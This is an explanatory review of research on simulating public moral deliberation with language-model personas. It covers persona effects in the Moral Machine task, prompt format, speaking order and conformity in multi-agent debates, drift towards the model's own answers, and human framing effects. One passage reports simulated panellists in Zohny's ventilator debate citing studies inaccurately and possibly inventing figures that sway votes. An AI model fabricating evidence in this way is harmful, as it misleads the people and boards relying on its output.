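*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated groups with real ones to find out whether persona effects resemble real differences. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B were given 10,000 problems about whom a self-driving car should save. The models answered as 14 personas in seven contrasting pairs, with each persona described in a few words, such as "a conservative person" or "a progressive person". The human answers came from the original Moral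 Machine experiment, an online survey in which about 460,000 people also gave details about themselves.

For each group, Kim and colleagues calculated nine preferences, such as saving the young over the old or people over pets, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The distance between two groups is then

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(v_i^{(1)} - v_i^{(2)}\right)^2}$$

where $v_i^{(1)}$ and $v_i^{(2)}$ are the two groups' values for preference $i$. Two groups that differ by 0.1 on all nine preferences are 0.3 apart.

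| Groups compared | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Female and male | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Western and Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Less and more educated | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Not religious and very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
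| Higher and lower income | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Averaged over the seven rows, the distance is 0.16 for people and 0.18 for GPT-4o. These averages are close even though GPT-4o responds to the wrong attributes, so they are not enough to show that it simulates people well. Age makes the largest difference in people and the smallest in GPT-4o, while political views make four times as much difference in GPT-4o as in people.

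Much of GPT-4o's political gap concerns social status. Its conservative persona tended to save people of higher status, and its progressive persona tended to save people of lower status. Real progressives and conservatives both leaned towards saving people of higher status, as did every other human group in the comparison. The model's progressive answers seem to apply an assumed progressive view of status to car accidents, where real progressives apparently don't apply it. As a result, the distance between its progressive persona and real progressives (1.16) was larger than the distance between its answers without a persona and those of people overall (0.85). GPT-3.5 did better by this measure, since 13 of its 14 personas were closer to the matching human group than its answers without a persona were to those of people overall.

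These comparisons have several weaknesses. People in the survey placed themselves on a scale from conservative to progressive, and many chose the middle, whereas "a conservative person" suggests someone more committed. The human gap might be wider between people with strong political views. Llama 2 gave a usable answer only 7% of the time as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person, so its results are weak evidence. The scenarios also follow the method of Takemoto's study, and Oh and Demberg showed that with this method a preference for the label "Case 1" can look like a moral preference. This affects comparisons between personas less than it affects the preferences themselves, unless a persona also changes how strongly the model prefers the label.

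Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with American opinion surveys. They compared different training stages of the same model, and in six of eight comparisons the version that responded more to personas was worse at reproducing people's answers. Much of this gap came from overconfidence, and it almost disappeared when they adjusted each model's temperature to fit human answers. But changing the temperature can't change which of two groups a model predicts will be more in favour of something. The models got that right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two random halves of the human respondents agreed on it 95% of the time.

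Jang and colleagues found that, on Korean policy questions, GPT-6-sol got the direction of the difference between two demographic groups right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. None of their six models got the direction right in a majority of comparisons.

Simulated individuals in the same experiment also differed too little from one another. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same two options from a list 4% to 8% of the time, depending on the question. Two simulated respondents did so 46% to 47% of the time, although each had a different life story. In an American version of the survey, 97% of simulated people chose the position on abortion that 61% of real people held. The model gave nearly everyone the same opinion, so this is not a stereotype of any group. A hospital panel could have both problems if the model exaggerated the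 differences it associates with political or religious labels and ignored most of what distinguishes one churchgoer or one lorry driver from the next.

Even if a simulator got group differences right, the board would still not know what Margaret thinks. Suppose that 60% of Catholic women her age oppose assisted dying. A simulator that makes her oppose it on every run exaggerates the effect of her faith. One that makes her oppose it on 60% of runs is accurate about the group, but it gives the board only a statistic about people like her. To do better, the designer has to give the model more information about Margaret and decide how to present it.

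### Describing the same person in another way

Costa and colleagues, *Synthetic Socratic Debates* and the Moral Machine study all used moral questions to compare different people. The studies that compared different descriptions mostly used opinion surveys and other tasks, so it is less certain how far their results apply to moral verdicts.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers and found that persona prompts differ in two main ways. The first is how they present the role. A prompt may tell the model that it is the person ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person in the third person, or have it continue an interview in which the person has already stated their gender and race. The second is how they convey the person's identity, which may be through a name ("Ms. Hernandez"), a plain description ("a Hispanic woman") or labelled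 categories ("a person of gender 'female'"). Combining the three options for each gave nine types of prompt, which the paper tested on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The models first wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of gender and race. Lutz and colleagues counted the words that were significantly more common for a group than for white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for Asian ones. Prompts that used names or interviews produced the fewest such words in all five models. The way a prompt presented the persona could even change the language of the response. When an English prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of a person explicitly described as Hispanic, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were not in English. When the same information appeared in an interview, all of them were in English.

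The effect on opinions was much smaller. The researchers had the models answer 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys and measured how far the answers were from those of the real group. For OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate model, the average distance was between 0.12 and 0.14 for every type of prompt, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Format may therefore affect how simulated residents talk about themselves more than it affects their votes. But two of the other models did worse than random answers under these conditions, so it would be unwise to rely on this result for a panel.

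Moving the same details from a direct instruction to an interview mostly changes just the format. Replacing "a Hispanic woman" with "Ms. Hernandez" also changes the information, because a name only suggests a person's background and may suggest other things as well. The models sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans as belonging to people living in France. Names may reduce stereotyping partly because they give the model less definite information about who the person is. The survey results fit this explanation. OLMo-2-7B's distance from the real groups fell to 0.12 when an interview stated the details explicitly, but stayed at 0.14 when the interview gave only a name.

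Zhou and colleagues tested whether the effects of particular details stay the same when the wording changes. They used 57 attributes, which they stated in sentences such as "You use a wheelchair for mobility" or "You accept moderate risk". The questions, each with two possible answers, were divided about equally between opinions, everyday decisions and judgments of other people's behaviour, so some of them were moral questions in a broad sense. If $v$ and $v'$ are two values of an attribute, such as high and low tolerance of risk, the effect of that attribute on a question is

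$$d = \log\frac{P(A \mid v)}{P(B \mid v)} - \log\frac{P(A \mid v')}{P(B \mid v')}$$

If a model favours answer A by three to one for someone who likes risk and is evenly split for someone who avoids it, $d$ is log 3, or about 1.1.

The researchers compared these effects before and after post-training. For each attribute and type of question, they estimated a multiplier for how much post-training strengthened or weakened the effect. In OLMo-3, for example, post-training strengthened most effects but weakened that of gender. They used multipliers estimated from 181 questions to predict the effects on 45 new ones. In six of seven models, separate multipliers predicted these effects better than a single multiplier shared by all attributes, although only two of the improvements were clearly more than chance. The gain was modest even in OLMo-3, where the typical error fell by about 4%.

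They then reworded the prompt, including by describing the persona in the third person. In all six models they tested, the multipliers from the old wording gave worse predictions than multipliers re-estimated from the new wording. In three models, the old multipliers were even worse than assuming that post-training had changed every effect by the same factor. Changing only the sample answers in the prompt hurt predictions less, and the old multipliers often remained useful.

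The old and new multipliers had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 when the calculation included their shared average level, so a simple check would have missed how they differed. Without that level, which leaves only the differences between attributes, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.63. If faith influences the simulated residents more than age does under one wording, a designer shouldn't assume that it will under another.

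The loss of accuracy was small in absolute terms. Re-estimating the multipliers improved the predictions by 1% to 4% of the total squared size of the persona effects. The experiment measured how training changes persona effects, not how many verdicts change, so it doesn't show how often rewriting a persona flips a verdict. It does show that a detail's influence depends partly on the prompt in which it appears, at least in small models.

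### When a longer description adds facts

Sometimes the designer wants to vary the facts, because a fuller account of Margaret should be able to change her vote. The designer then needs a way to separate the effect of the extra facts from the effect of the extra words.

Adding text to a persona description can weaken the influence of the facts already in it. Zhou and colleagues inserted single traits into full profiles, some several pages long, and found that in models without post-training a trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. Some of this drop is reasonable, because a sentence calling someone empathetic adds little if the profile already shows how they treat their family. But the researchers couldn't separate this explanation from the effects of prompt length or the sentence's position, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the model's calculations.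 Either way, adding four pages about Margaret's garden may unintentionally reduce the influence of her faith.

Jang and colleagues show that a longer description can have unpredictable effects. They asked GPT-6-sol eight two-answer policy questions, using four amounts of information about the person. The full profile gave age, sex, region, education, occupation, household and a life story. The short version gave only sex, age group, education and region. The table shows the percentage choosing a given position on three of the questions, and the average distance from the real survey results across all eight.

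| Position | Full profile | Demographics only | "Korean citizen" | No persona | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 12 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Adapting to climate change before switching energy sources | 97 | 89 | 19 | 1 | 70 |
| Easier home loans before special housing provisions for young families | 98 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Average distance from the real survey (points) | 31 | 30 | 39 | 41 | – |

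Adding occupation, household and life story to the demographic profiles cut support for renewable energy from 76% to 12% on the climate technology question, but moved answers to the other seven questions by only about 5 points on average. The fuller profiles were no more accurate overall. Their results were an average of 31 points from the real survey, compared with 30 for demographics alone.

The 12% is also specific to one model and one answer format. With the same full profiles, support for renewable energy was between 46% and 71% in the other five models. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol's personas the original survey question, which asks for a ranking of eight technologies, and scored the answers as the survey does, the figure was 94%. Changing the form of the question moved the result for these personas even further than removing their life stories did, so GPT-6-sol's choices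 between these two technologies are evidently not stable when it plays these people.

The fall from 76% to 12% is therefore not a pure format effect, because the facts changed, but it isn't clearly a legitimate content effect either. Probability theory offers a way to test which it is. If $x$ is the short description and $n$ stands for the further facts in a life story, then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_n P(n \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, n)$$

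The probability that someone who fits a short description says yes is the average probability across all the more specific kinds of people who fit it, weighted by how common each kind is. A life story can legitimately move one person from 76% to 12%. But if the stories are a fair sample of the people who fit the short descriptions, they can't legitimately move the group's average, because rises in support from some stories must offset drops from others.

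By this test, something was wrong with the simulated answers on climate technology. The life stories, which came from a collection of artificial profiles, may have described people unusually keen on recycling, or perhaps GPT-6-sol's answers to a short description don't reflect the whole range of people who fit it. Temperature may also have contributed, since the personas with full profiles answered at temperature zero, which exaggerates slight leanings, while the short versions answered at 0.7. Jang and colleagues didn't set out to separate these explanations, but they found that raising the temperature to 1 left the average distance from the real survey at 31 points.

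The hospital's designer could run the same test by writing a few dozen different lives for a 71-year-old Catholic widow who used to be a nurse, running each one many times, and comparing their average vote with that of a persona given only that short description. Differences in votes between the lives would be effects of content. A clear difference between their average vote and the short-description persona's would suggest a fault in the simulator or in the choice of lives.

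This test works for a kind of person, but Margaret is one particular person, and the designer may want to know how a fuller account of her should be presented. In that case, the designer can vary the facts and the format separately. Here are some made-up probabilities that Margaret approves of the policy:

| | Basic facts | Basic facts and her husband's illness |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.30 | 0.50 |
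| Story | 0.35 | 0.70 |

A designer who compared only the basic table with the full story would see approval rise by 0.40 and might attribute all of it to the husband's illness. The other two cells show that the illness adds 0.20 in a table and 0.35 in a story, or about 0.28 on average. Changing the table to a story adds the remaining 0.12 or so on average, with an increase of only 0.05 when Margaret's prompt contains just basic facts and 0.20 when it includes the illness.

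Filling in the table requires a story and a list with exactly the same facts, which is hard to achieve. One solution is to write the story first, then make the list by having someone who hasn't seen the designer's notes write down every fact in the story. Even then, the story will emphasize some facts more than the list does. Half the story may be about the three years when Margaret nursed her husband, while those years take up one line of twenty in the list.

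Whether that emphasis is part of the content depends on who chose it. If Margaret told the story herself and spent half of it on her husband, the emphasis reflects what matters to her, and a list that leaves it out describes her less well. If the designer or a language model wrote the story from her survey answers, the emphasis is the writer's and is part of the setup. The designer could estimate its influence by having several writers each write a story from the same answers and measuring how much Margaret's vote varies across the stories.

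## Do the panel's membership, the speaking order and the discussion change the conclusion?

A resident's vote can depend on who else is on the panel, who has already spoken and how much the members argue before voting. Membership is a fact about the people, while the speaking order, the stated aim of the discussion and the number of rounds are part of the setup.

### Replacing two members

Zohny asked two simulated panels how a group of English hospitals should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. OpenAI's o3 model played all six personas on each panel, and four of the six sat on both. They had four rules to choose from:

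- The reassessment rule lets a committee check patients every 48 hours and move a ventilator from someone who is getting worse to someone else.
- The lottery rule ranks patients by their chances of survival and settles ties with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and health-service staff.
- The one-shot rule allocates ventilators once, by the same kind of ranking, and forbids taking one away for another patient's sake.
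- The last rule favours essential workers, and nobody voted for it.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist (judges by outcomes) | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-shot |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | – |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | – |
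| Deontologist (judges by duties) | – | One-shot |
| Legal arbiter | – | Lottery |

The lottery won 4–2 on both panels. The paper's abstract says the new members changed the final positions of four continuing personas, but the vote tables show only three changes, because the disability-rights advocate chose the lottery both times.

The totals are identical, but the panels differed more on whether a committee may take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another, which neither the lottery rule nor the one-shot rule allows. The first panel split 4–2 on that question, and the second was unanimous.

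The consequentialist's change of mind is the hardest to interpret. On the first panel, this persona calculated that reassessment would save six to nine more lives than rules that never allow a ventilator to be moved. On the second, it preferred the lottery after putting numbers on lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff. The persona didn't explain how it arrived at its new numbers, and Zohny calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient", though a real consequentialist could also change their mind after hearing a lawyer describe the legal risks.

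Zohny ran each debate once, so the results don't show how much the votes would change if the same panel debated again. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol's personas the same policy questions again, 16% of the answers changed. If each of the four personas who stayed on the ventilator panel had a 16% chance of voting differently in a rerun, at least three would switch by chance only about 1% of the time. Votes probably vary more when a whole debate is rerun, because the model writes every speech afresh. With a 30% chance per persona, three or more would switch 8% of the time, and with a 50% chance, 31%. These figures assume that the personas switch independently, but they hear the same speeches, so they may switch together. The new members plausibly caused the changes, but two runs can't establish this.

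Even if new members did change the conclusion, their perspectives might not be the cause. The legal arbiter told the panel that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator to reallocate it, and Zohny thinks this probably swayed the nurse and the consequentialist. A lawyer on a real committee could have the same effect by reporting the law correctly. But Zohny also found personas making things up. The care ethicist, for example, cited specific studies inaccurately. If a simulated Shirin invented a complication rate for the lethal drug and Tom changed his vote because of it, the change would come from the model's error, not from having a doctor on the panel.

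### Who speaks first

The effect of speaking order is easier to measure because the participants stay the same. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without personas, debate the 1,000 Reddit posts on which human commenters disagreed most. The posts came from the forum that the researchers also used for their study of rewritten dilemmas.

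In a simultaneous debate, two models each give a verdict and an explanation. If they disagree, each receives the other's response and answers again, for up to four rounds. In a sequential debate, the second model receives the first model's verdict before giving its own.

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its opening verdict in simultaneous debates. It did so on 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% and Gemini on 41.2%. But GPT-4.1 readily followed an earlier speaker. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round, compared with 66% when the two answered simultaneously.

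When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only 40% of debates ended after one round. That is also well below the 66% agreement when the models answered independently, so Claude seems to have agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict. How often the same two models appear to agree can therefore depend on which one speaks first.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate the reasons for giving a verdict. When model $m$ judges dilemma $d$ in round $r$, each possible verdict $v$ gets a score:

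$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\,n^{\text{prev}}_{vd,r} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\,n^{\text{within}}_{vd,r}$$

The scores become probabilities in the same way that token scores do at temperature 1. The terms are:

- $\theta_{mv}$, how much the model favours this verdict in general. GPT-4.1, for example, blamed only the other person in 79% to 85% of its opening verdicts.
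- $\phi_{dv}$, how strongly this dilemma favours the verdict, whichever model is judging.
- $\alpha_m$, the model's inertia, which adds to the score of the verdict it gave in the previous round. (The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.)
- $\gamma_{\text{prev},m}$, its conformity to earlier rounds, which counts once for each time another participant gave the verdict in one of them.
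- $\gamma_{\text{within},m}$, its conformity within the round, which counts once for each participant who has already given the verdict in the current round. It plays no part in simultaneous debates.

The table gives the estimates as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of giving the verdict double, and 1 means no effect.

| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
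|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Given these numbers, GPT-4.1 can be stubborn in a simultaneous debate and conformist in a sequential one. Suppose its general tendencies and the dilemma leave it evenly split between two verdicts, and in round 1 it chose one while its opponent chose the other. In round 2 of a simultaneous debate, it has about an 87% chance of repeating its verdict, because its inertia is much stronger than its conformity to earlier rounds. In a sequential debate where the opponent has just repeated the other verdict, the chance falls to about 41%.

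The inertia estimates may partly reflect a model's particular view of a particular dilemma, because the equation has a term for each model's general preferences and one for each dilemma, but none for the combination of the two. If GPT-4.1 would find a particular poster at fault on every run, that consistency counts as inertia. This is a serious possibility, because GPT-4.1's opening verdicts in debates matched its verdicts when judging alone about 86% of the time. The problem is less serious for the estimate of conformity within the round, since a firm view of the case should make a model less likely to follow the others. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed for differences between individual debates, GPT-4.1's odds ratio for conformity within the round fell from about 9 to about 6, and the ranking of the three models stayed the same.

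Speaking order also affected which verdict the models agreed on. Debates between all three models ended in consensus on nearly every dilemma. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the models blamed only the other person, the verdict GPT-4.1 favoured, in over 70% of cases. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Other models respond to speaking order differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but an earlier speaker's verdict roughly halved its odds of giving the same verdict. A designer who finds that the first speaker tends to win in GPT-4.1 panels could be wrong to expect the same in panels simulated with DeepSeek.

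Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and they note that newer reasoning models have replaced the ones they tested. Their debates were also between different models, whereas one model would probably play all six residents, who would then share a tendency to follow or resist earlier speakers. If that tendency resembled GPT-4.1's, Shirin could gain much more influence than the other five by speaking first, and a reader of the transcript might attribute that influence to her medical expertise.

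### The stated aim of the debate

Prompting a model for a debate can change its verdict before anyone else has spoken. Gemini's opening verdict in simultaneous debates matched its verdict when judging alone only about 54% of the time. Alone, it blamed everyone involved about 25% of the time and only the other person 27% of the time. In the opening round of a debate, these figures were about 7% and 51%. Three separate solo runs gave almost identical proportions, so chance can't explain the difference. But the two prompts differ in several ways, any of which could be responsible. The solo prompt describes the model as a tool and specifies one paragraph in JSON, while the debate prompt gives it a name, a fellow debater and up to two paragraphs.

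The debate prompt also told the models that finding the correct verdict was their "number one priority" and that they shouldn't switch to an incorrect one for the sake of consensus. Removing these goals had no effect on how often the models changed their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen then replaced them with either balanced goals, which made consensus as important as correctness, or adversarial goals, which told each model to prioritise convincing its opponent. The table shows the percentage of simultaneous debates that ended without agreement.

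| Debaters | Original goals | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4 | 7.3 | 23.9 |

All three models changed their verdicts more often under the balanced goals. GPT-4.1 had the largest increase but remained the least flexible. The paper states that consensus did not rise, but its figures show that it did for the two pairs that included GPT-4.1. In one of those pairs, failures to agree fell by more than half. The small increase in failures between Claude and Gemini could easily be chance. Under the adversarial goals, the models changed their verdicts less often and failed to agree more often in every pair.

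A sentence about the purpose of the meeting could therefore determine whether the hospital's board hears that the residents agree. Real committees also respond to their instructions, so some effect is reasonable. But a designer who wants to know whether the residents would agree has to tell them how much agreement matters, which could itself change whether they agree.

### Speaking without an audience

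Discussion can also push verdicts in a particular direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good, from 1 to 7. Each model judged alone, then in groups of two or three identical copies, without personas, that talked for six rounds. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, working in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch. All six models shifted towards accepting direct harm, but GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

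Every member of the group is the same model, so differences between models can't explain the shift. It could come from exposure to the other members' responses, or from spending six rounds on the question instead of answering it once. Comparing a group with a single judge doesn't separate these explanations.

Jang and colleagues tested whether agents change sides even when they can't see what other agents say. In their ordinary debates, six agents with Korean personas argued a policy question over three rounds, with three on each side according to their own survey answers. Between 41% and 50% of agents changed sides, depending on the model. In the comparison condition, called a sealed monologue, the same agents spoke for three rounds but saw only their own earlier turns. Between 39% and 44% still changed sides.

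The panels also ended with nearly the same split between sides in both conditions. With GPT-6-sol, the average number of agents on a given side differed by at most 0.25 between conditions on six of the seven questions. For five of the six models, all except Qwen-3.8-flash, the data ruled out an average difference of more than half an agent.

This drift depends on the agents producing arguments, even if nobody hears them. When Jang and colleagues repeated the survey without letting anyone speak, some answers changed, but the panels stayed close to an even split. They ran this test because the way the panels were filled could have explained some of the drift. On several questions nearly all the personas preferred the same side, so the designers had to fill half the seats from a small minority. If those agents had chosen the unpopular side partly by chance, they would tend to switch back when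 asked again.

The other participants had some influence that the averages don't show. In individual panels, the final count differed between debate and monologue by 0.32 agents more than it did between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this excess came from the one question that closely divided GPT-6-sol's personas, whether to protect the environment through stricter enforcement or voluntary efforts. On that question the excess was 1.2 agents out of six, enough to turn a tie into a majority. The hospital's question is supposed to be divisive, so the residents might influence each other more than the overall average suggests.

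### One line about the starting position

Agents changed sides much less often when Jang and colleagues added a line to the first-round prompt stating which side each agent supported. Depending on the model, 40% to 50% of agents changed sides without the line and 0% to 27% with it. On one question about climate policy, GPT-6-sol's panels ended 6–0 without the line and 3–3 with it.

When the line only repeats the answer an agent has just given in the survey, it adds no new fact about the person or the policy. By the definition used for the hospital panel, its very large effect therefore counts as an effect of the setup. It's less clear whether the line should be included. Real people remember what they said a few minutes ago, so an agent with no record of its own vote is unrealistic. But a model might read "You support this side" as an order to keep supporting it, and Jang and colleagues say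 they can't rule this out.

The agents seem to base their votes largely on what they said earlier in the discussion. When the researchers removed an agent's own turns from the transcript before the final survey, many more agents changed sides, even though the prompt had restated their position at the start. In a test with GPT-6-sol, removing the turns of another agent on the same side made no difference.

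Another experiment varied the stated source of an argument. Each agent read one argument against its current position on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93% of the time when the prompt attributed the argument to their own last turn, 75% when it gave no source, 34% when it attributed the argument to an expert, and 18% when it attributed it to another participant. In all six models, attributing the argument to another participant made it less persuasive than giving no source. A designer could therefore change how much the residents influence each other by removing their names from the transcript.

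A reader can't detect any of this from the quality of the discussion. Two language models scored the debates on how well the agents justified their views, how respectful they were, how much they appealed to the common good and whether they responded to each other. Panels in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as the others on everything except appeals to the common good. A board that judged the residents' discussion by its transcript could easily mistake six fixed votes for the result of careful listening, or the reverse.

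### Where the votes drift

If agents move without hearing each other, something in the model must determine the direction. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents drift towards the model's own view. They simulated Republicans and Democrats debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, mostly with GPT-3.5, and had them repeatedly rate the seriousness of the issue from 0 to 10 during the debate. The only identity given to a third debater was "You are an American". Its ratings stayed steady, while the partisans' ratings gradually moved towards them. The partisans' ratings moved the same way when the third debater was absent.

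Pairs of simulated Republicans became more moderate as they talked. Among real people, discussion with like-minded partners often makes views more extreme.

The best evidence for the model's influence comes from an experiment in which Taubenfeld and colleagues retrained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers written from one partisan point of view. The debaters' persona prompts stayed the same, but their positions in later debates moved towards the new bias. Changing the model alone can therefore change where a debate ends, at least in models that are now very old.

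The later results of Jang and colleagues partly fit this account. On six of their seven questions, GPT-6-sol's panels ended at similar positions whether all six agents started on one side, all started on the other, or they started evenly split. But those positions did not always match the view the model gives without a persona. When asked whether adapting to climate change should come before switching energy sources, GPT-6-sol almost never put adaptation first without a persona, yet almost every agent did so by the end of a debate, as most of its personas had in the survey. Agents in these debates seem to drift towards the answers the model gives when playing this kind of person, which makes the drift harder to predict by asking the model without a persona.

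A plausible debate among agents with real people's details can reach the opposite conclusion from a real panel. Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey records of real respondents and compared them with the citizens' panel that deliberated on the two reactors in 2017. Among the panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 59.3% before the three-day session and 59.2% after it. In the simulated debates, all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. Monologues also produced majorities for halting, and final support differed from the debates by at most nine percentage points. The simulation lacked the experts and moderators of the real session, so a better simulation might still match the panel.

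### New instructions for a citizens' assembly

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared three sets of instructions for groups of five agents, across 11 model configurations and 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. In the first, agents only answered a survey twice. In the second, they discussed the topic with a brief instruction to deliberate. In the third, they discussed it with a longer prompt that asked them to give reasons, consider others' perspectives, aim for the common good and avoid premature consensus.

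The main outcome was not which policy won but how well the agents' policy preferences matched their reasons. In the survey, each agent rated a list of considerations and ranked a list of policies. For each pair of agents, $r_C$ is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and $r_P$ the correlation between their policy rankings. The Deliberative Reason Index is then

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |r_C - r_P|$$

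where $n$ is the number of pairs. It equals 1 if every two agents agree about policy exactly as much as they agree about the considerations. Joyce and Ben could vote on opposite sides and still score well, provided that they also disagreed about what matters.

Human assemblies raised their score by about 0.099 on average. The longer prompt raised the simulated groups' score by about 0.029, with a 95% interval that just includes zero, and the brief instruction had a smaller effect. The score fell on some ethically contested topics, such as a Swedish city's policy on begging.

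The simulated groups also started with about a third as much diversity as human ones. This is unsurprising, since the agents in a group had no personas and ran at temperature zero, usually on the same model. Flechtner therefore ran a pilot with personas based on clusters of real participants' answers. Diversity rose above the human level, but the score didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations, but about as much as before about policies. In human assemblies, agreement about policies rose more.

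Flechtner concludes that the agents tend to adjust their reasons to fit their preferences. If that were all that happened, the reasons and preferences should have matched better, but they didn't. A simpler explanation may be that the second questionnaire showed each agent its earlier answers and the persona prompt told it to maintain its viewpoint consistently. Together, these could have kept the policy rankings from changing, given how strongly a single line about the Korean agents' position kept them from changing it. The pilot had only 60 runs on three topics, so it can't show which explanation is right.

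### Does discussion make the setup matter less?

Discussion could correct framing effects. If one wording of the hospital's question led Tom to overlook that the patient takes the drug, Shirin could point it out, and the two wordings would then produce more similar votes. None of these experiments tested this directly. A direct test would give the same residents two wordings, collect private votes before and after the discussion, and compare the setup share at the two stages.

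The Korean debates suggest one way discussion could help. Most of GPT-6-sol's panels ended in about the same place however they started, so a wording that affected only the opening votes might have little influence on the final ones. But the same convergence removes differences between the people. In the earlier example where residents and wordings have equal influence, A approves with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, and B with 0.5 and 0.1. If discussion moves both residents halfway towards their average under each wording, A's probabilities become 0.8 and 0.4, and B's become 0.6 and 0.2. The wording still changes each resident's approval by 0.4, but the difference between the residents falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the setup share rises from 50% to 80%.

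A discussion also requires choices that separate interviews don't, such as who speaks first, what the residents are trying to achieve and whether the prompt reminds them of their votes. Each of these choices substantially changed the results in at least some models. On present evidence, simulating a discussion is more likely to increase the setup's influence on the verdict than to reduce it. This is least certain for divisive questions, where the agents did influence each other, perhaps sometimes with good arguments.

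## Are people as sensitive to framing as the models that simulate them?

People also give different moral verdicts when the wording of a question changes, so a framing effect in a simulated panel is a fault only to the extent that it differs from the human effect. If the hospital's two wordings would produce different results in the real town, a faithful simulation should show a difference of the same size and in the same direction.

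Suppose that 60% of the townspeople would support "offering assisted dying" and 50% would support "helping terminally ill patients to end their lives". If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that approve under the two wordings, the excess framing effect is

$$\text{excess} = (p_1 - p_2)_{\text{simulation}} - (p_1 - p_2)_{\text{people}}$$

The townspeople's effect is 0.10. A simulation in which approval falls from 75% to 35% has an effect of 0.40 and an excess of 0.30. A simulation with 55% approval under both wordings is perfectly robust, but its excess is −0.10 because it does not reproduce the townspeople's response to the wording. If approval rises from 50% to 60%, the excess is −0.20. A flip rate would not reveal this last error because it does not measure the direction of the change.

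Human sensitivity to framing can excuse a simulator's sensitivity only when a real person could encounter the same change, such as a different wording on a ballot paper. Voters don't receive their own lives as a table or a second-person paragraph, so the effects of persona format count fully as simulator error. The same is true of the effects of the system prompt and the choice of model, which also have no human equivalent.

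### How far wording moves people

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the participants who read this description, 72% favoured the certain programme. Another group read the same options described by deaths, with "400 people will die" for the certain programme, and only 22% favoured it.

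Moral dilemmas that involve no gamble show similar effects. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas worded in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced the answers. According to *Moral judgment reloaded*, "kill" inclines people towards doing nothing and "save" towards acting. Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of the dilemmas, which changed the answers in a series where the dilemmas were all of one kind but had no major effect in two other series.

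*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants, to estimate the typical size of the effect. The measure was $d$, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The average $d$ was 0.50 when different people read the two versions. Small studies found suspiciously large effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22.

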